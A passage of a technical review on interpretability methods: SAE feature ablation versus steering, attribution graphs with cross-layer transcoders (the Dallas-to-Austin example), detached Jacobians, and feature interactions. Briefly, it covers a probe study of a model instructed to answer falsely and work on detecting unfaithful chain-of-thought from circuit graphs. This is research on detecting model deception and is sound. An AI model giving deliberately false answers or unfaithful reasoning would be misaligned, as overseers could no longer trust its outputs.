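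Cho and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing other features whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the same embedding. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the single-token features lowered the logit by 0.475 on average, while removing the comparison features lowered it by only 0.035. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drops were 1.91 and 1.32, so the direction alone may explain much of the effect there. Few comparison features were close matches, so these figures could understate the direction's role.

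### Differences between layers and between dictionaries

In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature from the last quarter of the layers lowered its token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one from the first quarter. Removing early features caused more total disturbance in the layers that followed. Cho and colleagues infer that early features mainly feed later computation, while late features act on the output. But total disturbance is biased toward early features because they have more layers after them. Llama-3.1-8B also shows nearly the opposite pattern for the output, with the token's logit falling by an average of 1.83 at layer 1, 0.99 at layer 16 and 0.28 at layer 29.

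Cho and colleagues base their claim about SAE families on the last column of the table, which gives the share of features whose token stayed within twice its earlier rank in a logit lens reading at the same layer. They interpret the high LlamaScope figures as redundancy, meaning that other features keep the token in place. But they used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other families only on Gemma, so the difference could come from the models. The logit lens may also already rank the token very low in an early Llama layer, and a token that falls from rank 20,000 to 39,000 would count as having kept its place.

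Their comparisons within one model are more informative. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") lowered its logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. In another test, they used four SAEs on the same layer that differed in how many features could be active at once:

| Features active at once | Average change in logit |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
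| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

This is probably because the same information is split among more active features, so each carries less of it. The model is the same in all four rows, so a small ablation effect may reflect the dictionary more than how the model uses the concept.

### Readable features and features that drive behaviour

The text on which a feature is active shows that the feature carries information, but the model may not use it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this gap with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe measured truthfulness from the stream at layer 20.

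They ranked the layer's 16,384 SAE features in two ways. For the probe, they used the size of $w \cdot d_i$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. For the model, they used the average size of the derivative of

$$M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$$

with respect to the feature's activation. The two top-200 lists had only 22 features in common. That is nine times what chance would produce, but it leaves out most of what the probe reads.

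Tiwari and colleagues then removed three sets of 16 features. Removing features on both lists changed the model's answer on 13.0 per cent of statements, compared with 6.1 per cent for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0 per cent for random features. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as much as removing the shared ones, even though it changed fewer answers. Removing 54 shared features changed the answer on 26.9 per cent of statements. The model always answered with a valid "True" or "False", so the changes don't reflect a breakdown in its output.

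The shared features had an advantage, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on $M$. But the three sets ranked in the same order when the researchers chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. A feature that is inactive on the text can't affect an answer, even if its direction matches the probe's perfectly. A set of 16 features chosen by both direction and activation changed 17.6 per cent of answers, compared with 6.1 per cent for the 16 features closest to the probe's direction.

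Across 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and only 4 the other way. Removing them did not make the model honest. The features push it towards answering "True", so calling them truth features because a truth probe reads them would misdescribe what they do here.

### Why steering and ablation disagree

The two tests can give four combinations of results:

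| Amplifying raises the token | Removing lowers the token | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | later layers use the feature at its ordinary strength |
| yes | no | another feature does the same work, later layers offset the removal, or the amplified strength never occurs naturally |
| no | yes | the feature works only together with something that the steering prompt lacks |
| no | no | the feature affects something else, such as attention, or has no effect |

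Redundancy is easiest to find by removing similar features together. In the earlier example, "war" remains the top token until both "war" features are removed. Logits can reveal redundancy before the top token changes, but they may not show it if a later layer responds fully to either feature and no more strongly to both, because removing one won't change that response.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments with groups of features seem to show this kind of redundancy. On Qwen, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three, 7 of 72 texts had meaningless codes where ingredients or steps should have been. When they suppressed one feature strongly enough to distort the stream by a similar amount, only 1 of 90 texts had such codes, and with random directions 6 of 2,400 did. Five other groups of three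 features never produced the codes, although they damaged the text in other ways. The researchers conclude that the model can compensate for losing any one of the three features but not all three.

But they subtracted a fixed amount at every token, even where the features were inactive, instead of removing the features by subtracting $a\,d$. In the three-token example, subtracting 4 units of a "war" feature with activation 2 leaves the stream at −2 in that dimension, a value that the feature never produces. On Qwen, the combined vector had a length of about 955, compared with an average of 1,577 for the stream. This strong push in the opposite direction may have caused the model to fail. On Llama, part of the difference between suppressing one feature and suppressing three came from the size of the subtracted vector. Suppressing one feature at the same coefficient produced no degenerate text,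 but suppressing it at the group's total strength produced degenerate text in 12.5 per cent of cases, compared with 20.8 per cent for the group.

Later layers can also hide a feature's contribution by offsetting it. Suppose the "war" feature has activation 2 and adds 4 to the logit of "war". A later layer responds by lowering the logit by the same amount, up to a maximum of 4. Removing the feature also removes the later layer's response, so the logit doesn't change. If a researcher raises the activation to 20, the feature adds 40 and the later layer subtracts only 4, so steering has a large effect. The depletion neurons described earlier, which weaken what they detect, could behave like this. To find out, a researcher could repeat the removal while holding the later layers' outputs fixed, which in this example would lower the logit by 4.

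The reverse disagreement can occur when a feature affects the prediction only in combination with another feature. If the business feature needs a "trade" feature, for example, amplifying it after "I think" does nothing, but removing it after "trade" makes "war" less likely. Steering in text that already activates the feature, as DAFI does, would detect this.

Even in suitable text, the amplification may be unrealistically strong. The very strong amplification used in Arad and colleagues' output score is a reasonable way to find features that can control what the model writes. To learn what a feature ordinarily does, a researcher could instead record the range of its activations over a large corpus, steer only within that range, and check whether the effect on the token grows steadily from zero or appears only near the top.

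## Tracing one prediction from the prompt to the next token

A feature's description summarises its behaviour over many texts, so it may not describe what the feature does in a single prediction. The business feature may usually promote "war", for example, but contribute nothing to a particular prediction of "war". To explain a single prediction, researchers divide the predicted token's logit among the features active on the prompt, then trace what activated those features.

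### Dividing a logit among its sources

Because the final residual stream is a sum of contributions, a token's logit is also a sum, with one term for each contribution. (This treats the divisor in the final normalisation as a fixed number.) For a feature with activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$, and a token with unembedding row $u_t$, the term is

$$a\,(d \cdot u_t).$$

Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It accounts for how active the feature was on this prompt, which the plain projection of a decoder direction does not.

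In the three-token example with an extra later layer, the prompt ended in "summit", the final stream was $(3, 1, 5)$, and the model predicted "tariff" with a logit of 5. The embedding of "summit" contributed 1 to that logit, and the later layer contributed 4. The "war" feature is credited with $2 \times 0 = 0$. These figures add up exactly to the logit, but they don't show that the later layer was responding to the "war" feature and would have added nothing without it.

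Gradient-based attribution multiplies the feature's activation by the derivative of the logit with respect to that activation. The derivative for "tariff" is 2, so the "war" feature gets $2 \times 2 = 4$, which is correct here. But this number doesn't show which layer or feature carried the effect. The later layer also receives an attribution of 4 for the same effect, so researchers can't add attributions from different depths. The method also relies on the straight-line approximation, which fails when a response is saturated. Neither method explains why the feature was active.

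Marks and colleagues addressed some of this in 2024 with sparse feature circuits. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affected a chosen output, such as the model's preference for a singular verb over a plural one, and then how much the features affected each other. This gave them a graph of features instead of a ranked list. But the model's MLPs lie between SAE features in different layers, and their response to a feature changes with the text, so the links were local estimates of a nonlinear effect.

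### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by replacing the MLPs with transcoders. The method extends the one Dunefsky and colleagues used to connect transcoder features, and it has four steps.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ is the vector of feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

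$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

Each feature has one encoder direction and several decoder directions. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP outputs with reconstructions built from these features, and call the result the replacement model.

The second step adapts the replacement model to one prompt. It adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and fixes the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to the others) and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

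In the third step they compute the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is linear:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J^{*}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\ell} .$$

Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder direction of $t$. The matrix $J^{*}$ carries a vector between layers along the residual stream and through the fixed attention patterns. Unlike the Jacobians in Query Lens, it omits the MLPs' responses, because the graph represents them as separate features.

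The three-token example makes a small graph if one transcoder feature stands in for each of the other two layers:

| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "summit" | earlier feature | 1 |
| earlier feature | "war" feature | 3 |
| "war" feature | later feature | 2 |
| "war" feature | logit of "war" | +4 |
| later feature | logit of "war" | −2 |
| later feature | logit of "tariff" | +4 |
| "summit" | logit of "tariff" | +1 |
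| earlier feature | logit of "deal" | +3 |

The effects on each logit add up to its true value, such as $4 + 1 = 5$ for "tariff". The "war" feature receives an input of 3, and its bias of −1 reduces this to an activation of 2. The graph also shows how the "war" feature contributes indirectly to "tariff", which direct logit attribution could not show.

The last step is pruning, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every link and rescale the links into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled links, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

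$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

In the example, the links into "tariff" become 0.8 and 0.2. The "war" feature supplies all of the later feature's input, so its influence on "tariff" is $1 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the links. Since they use absolute sizes, a node can be kept for suppressing the predicted token.

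### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of the paper's prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

The researchers grouped features with similar roles by hand and labelled the groups. In the simplified graph, a "Dallas" group activates a "Texas" group, which promotes a "say Austin" group. The word "capital" activates a "capital" group, which promotes a "say a capital" group, which in turn promotes "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

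Researchers name features at the input end of the graph, such as "Dallas", after the text that activates them, and features at the output end, such as "say Austin", after the token they promote. Features in the middle are harder to label, so Ameisen and colleagues may combine activating examples, promoted tokens and the features' links in the graph. The graph shows the features that connect input to output, which a description such as "responds to tourism and promotes destinations" leaves out.

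Labeling a feature only from the text that activates it can place the feature at the wrong step of the model's computation. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. It is one of several features, including one for 7 and 8, that feed into a feature for sums ending in 5. They first thought it represented those sums, because a 5 followed in its activating examples. They were able to correct the label because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, which is impossible for most concepts.

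The features grouped under a "say" label can also vary between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A group labelled "say during" on one prompt may therefore share few features with the group that has the same role on another.

Some features affect words well beyond the next token. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features active on the line break, before the second line began. Changing the features at that position altered the last word of the second line, while changing them elsewhere had no effect. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Hanna and Ameisen have since set two conditions for claiming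 that a model plans a word. A feature must predict the word before the model writes it, and must causally affect whether the model writes it.

### Checking the graph against the model

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups, then tested the Dallas graph by intervening in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely intact, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

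Changes in the model's answer are stronger evidence for the graph than changes inside the model. Researchers alter what a feature writes up to a chosen layer, hold the MLP outputs fixed up to that point, and let only the later layers respond. Any direct effect within the fixed range must agree with the graph because it is the same linear calculation, whereas the effects on later features and on the answer could have disagreed with it. But researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the answer, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its normal size.

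Ameisen and colleagues also made broader checks, mostly on an 18-layer research model. The replacement model, with no error terms or fixed attention, chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. This figure leaves out the easiest predictions, because they excluded prompts that the original answered wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence. The largest transcoder for this model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for Haiku's, so Haiku's replacement model may well match the original less often.

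On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence that the graph predicted. Influence along all paths also predicted the effect on the output better than the direct link to the logit did, which supports tracing indirect paths. However, the local replacement model's response to a disturbance differs more from the original model's with each layer. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer and agreed much less after many layers, so individual links are more trustworthy than long chains of links.

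Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is informal, and the cases they published are the successes, but it is useful to anyone planning to explain a prediction chosen in advance.

The shortcut in the Dallas graph needs particular caution. A cross-layer feature for "Dallas" could write "Texas" at one layer and "Austin" at a later one, even if the model derives "Austin" from "Texas". The graph would then show two separate effects of "Dallas" instead of a chain through "Texas". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical model whose computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Its sparsity penalty encouraged this because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two.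 The paper also reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, avoid this shortcut, but their graphs are longer and have more error. On a prompt asking for Denmark as the counterpart of Copenhagen, the average path had 3.7 links with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The longer graph included a run of Copenhagen features that activated one another, some alternating with Denmark features. The cross-layer graph reduced this run to features in the first layer. If the original model also alternates between these features, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model reaches "Denmark".

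### Tools and uses since 2025

Anthropic has released an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, that computes these graphs for models with existing transcoders, and Neuronpedia has published replications by researchers from five organisations. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders. Training takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on an H100 processor for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and over 3,800 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version with a larger dictionary.

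Most of the manual work is grouping and labelling nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates the grouping. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a Gemma 3 model that also processes images, but still relies on experts to pick out the final circuit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses edited facts to locate knowledge within a graph.

Other researchers use the graphs to check written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for structural patterns that distinguish the graphs of sound reasoning steps from those of faulty ones. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words in a model's reasoning and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. Such a detector can be accurate even if its graphs are partly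 wrong, because graph errors may be more common when the reasoning is faulty. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that any particular path in a graph is real.

### An exact linear map from the prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, decomposes a prediction without training a dictionary. He freezes the normalisation divisors, the attention patterns and the nonlinear part of each MLP at their values for one prompt. What remains is linear. If $x_i$ is the embedding of the $i$th token, the final vector before the unembedding is

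$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+} x_i ,$$

where Golden calls the matrices $J_i^{+}$ the detached Jacobian. On models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the sum reproduced the real vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision.

Swish, a function some of these models use in their MLPs, is an example. It multiplies $x$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$. At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.881, so the output is 1.762. Freezing the factor at 0.881 gives a straight line with that slope, which has exactly the same output as Swish at $x = 2$. The ordinary derivative at that point is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.762.

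But the frozen line is worse than the ordinary derivative at predicting the effect of changing the input. At $x = 3$ the true output is 2.858. The frozen line gives 2.642, while adding the ordinary derivative to the output at 2 gives 2.852. Golden notes that his decomposition holds only at the input where he computed it, so it accounts for the output on this prompt but shouldn't be used to predict the effect of replacing a word.

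He then splits each matrix into pairs of directions using a standard technique, the singular value decomposition:

$$J_i^{+} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^{\top} .$$

Each pair resembles a feature that applies to one prompt only, with $q_k$ as its reading direction, $p_k$ as its writing direction and $\sigma_k$ as its strength. Given the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest reading directions corresponded to tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the strongest writing directions to "most" and "one". A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix.

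However, some reading directions matched tokens with no clear relation to the prompt. A pair with high strength can also contribute little, because its contribution is $\sigma_k (q_k \cdot x_i)\, p_k$, which is zero if the token's embedding is perpendicular to $q_k$. The near-perfect reconstruction does not show that the model uses these directions, since many different matrices would turn the same embeddings into the same output. Unlike an attribution graph, the method has no error terms, but it also has no reusable features whose meaning researchers could check on other text.

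### What a graph leaves out

Both methods fix the attention patterns, so neither explains why the model attended to one word and not another. Sometimes that is all there is to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". Models usually do this by attending to the word after the earlier "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted the later one.

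Suppose an attention head gives the earlier "Sally" a weight of 0.9 and carries over a vector that would add 5 points to the logit at full weight, so it contributes 4.5 points. With the weight fixed, the graph attributes all 4.5 points to features at the earlier "Sally". It attributes none to the features that matched the two "Aunt"s, although the weight might fall to zero without them. The intervention tests would not reveal this, because Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed in those too.

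The same gap appeared on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. An attention score depends on pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. With about a hundred active features at each position, every two positions have about 10,000 pairs to consider.

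Error terms break the chain differently, because they feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so tracing stops when it reaches one. If an error term supplied half of what the "war" feature receives in the small graph, "summit" would account for only 60 per cent of the influence on "tariff", down from 100. Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. In one real graph, for the prediction of "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via", the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

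A graph of active features also omits features whose inactivity affects the prediction. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are normally suppressed when a question is about a familiar person. To find them, the researchers paired prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and examined the features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This method works if researchers already suspect what kind of feature is missing.

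### Features that act together

Holding the nonlinear parts fixed makes effects add up, but only until they reach a feature's activation threshold. Suppose a target feature has encoder direction $(1, 1, 1)$ and a bias of −3. One feature contributes $(2, 0, 0)$ to the stream and another contributes $(0, 2, 0)$. Together they give the target an activation of $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, while either one alone leaves it at zero. The graph shows two equal links of 2, but removing either feature eliminates all of the activation rather than half.

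Researchers would like to find such links for the whole model instead of one prompt at a time, but the weights alone are a poor guide. Ameisen and colleagues found large inner products between the outputs of some features and the encoder directions of others that were never active on the same text. They got more interpretable links by multiplying each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. This correction handles suppression badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active alongside it.

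Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked directly for combinations. They considered sets of three SAE features: a state feature $s$ already in the stream before a layer, an update feature $u$ in the output of that layer's MLP, and a target feature $t$ in the stream afterwards. They scored each set by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[z_t]}{\text{std}(z_t)},$$

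where $z_t$ is the target's activation. In the example above, if the text contains neither feature, only the first, only the second or both equally often, the numerator is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25$. Without the threshold, the two contributions would simply add and the numerator would be zero.

They then removed the update feature wherever it and the state feature were both active, and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. Finally, they checked whether they would have found the same sets with a common shortcut, which links features whose decoder directions have high cosine similarity.

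| | Pythia-160M, layer 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Sets tested by removal | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both similarities below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both similarities below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

On Pythia, 70 per cent of the sets in which the update and target had a similarity of at least 0.7 showed strong effects, compared with 14.5 per cent of all sets. But most sets with strong effects had a similarity below 0.7. The Gemma result is weaker, and Droste and colleagues tested only the highest-ranked sets on that model, so it can't show what share of all strong effects the shortcut would miss.

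These results are stronger evidence against decoder similarity than against attribution graphs. Decoder similarity compares what two features write, whereas the links in an attribution graph depend on what the target reads and how active the source is. A very active update feature can therefore have a large effect on a target even when their decoder similarity is low.

The removal test also doesn't establish that the state feature matters. Droste and colleagues removed only the update feature, and only where the state feature was active, so the target might have changed just as much if the state feature had been inactive. The evidence for a combined effect comes from the score, which is a correlation. Sets that share an update and a target but differ in the state feature also count separately, which could inflate the totals.

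In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the state feature and measured the update feature, which changed strongly in 92 per cent of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs. Many of these sets may therefore be chains, in which the state feature activates the update feature and the update feature activates the target. Researchers could separate chains from combinations by removing the state feature while holding the update feature at its original activation. The target would stay the same in a pure chain but fall to zero in a combination like the one in the example.
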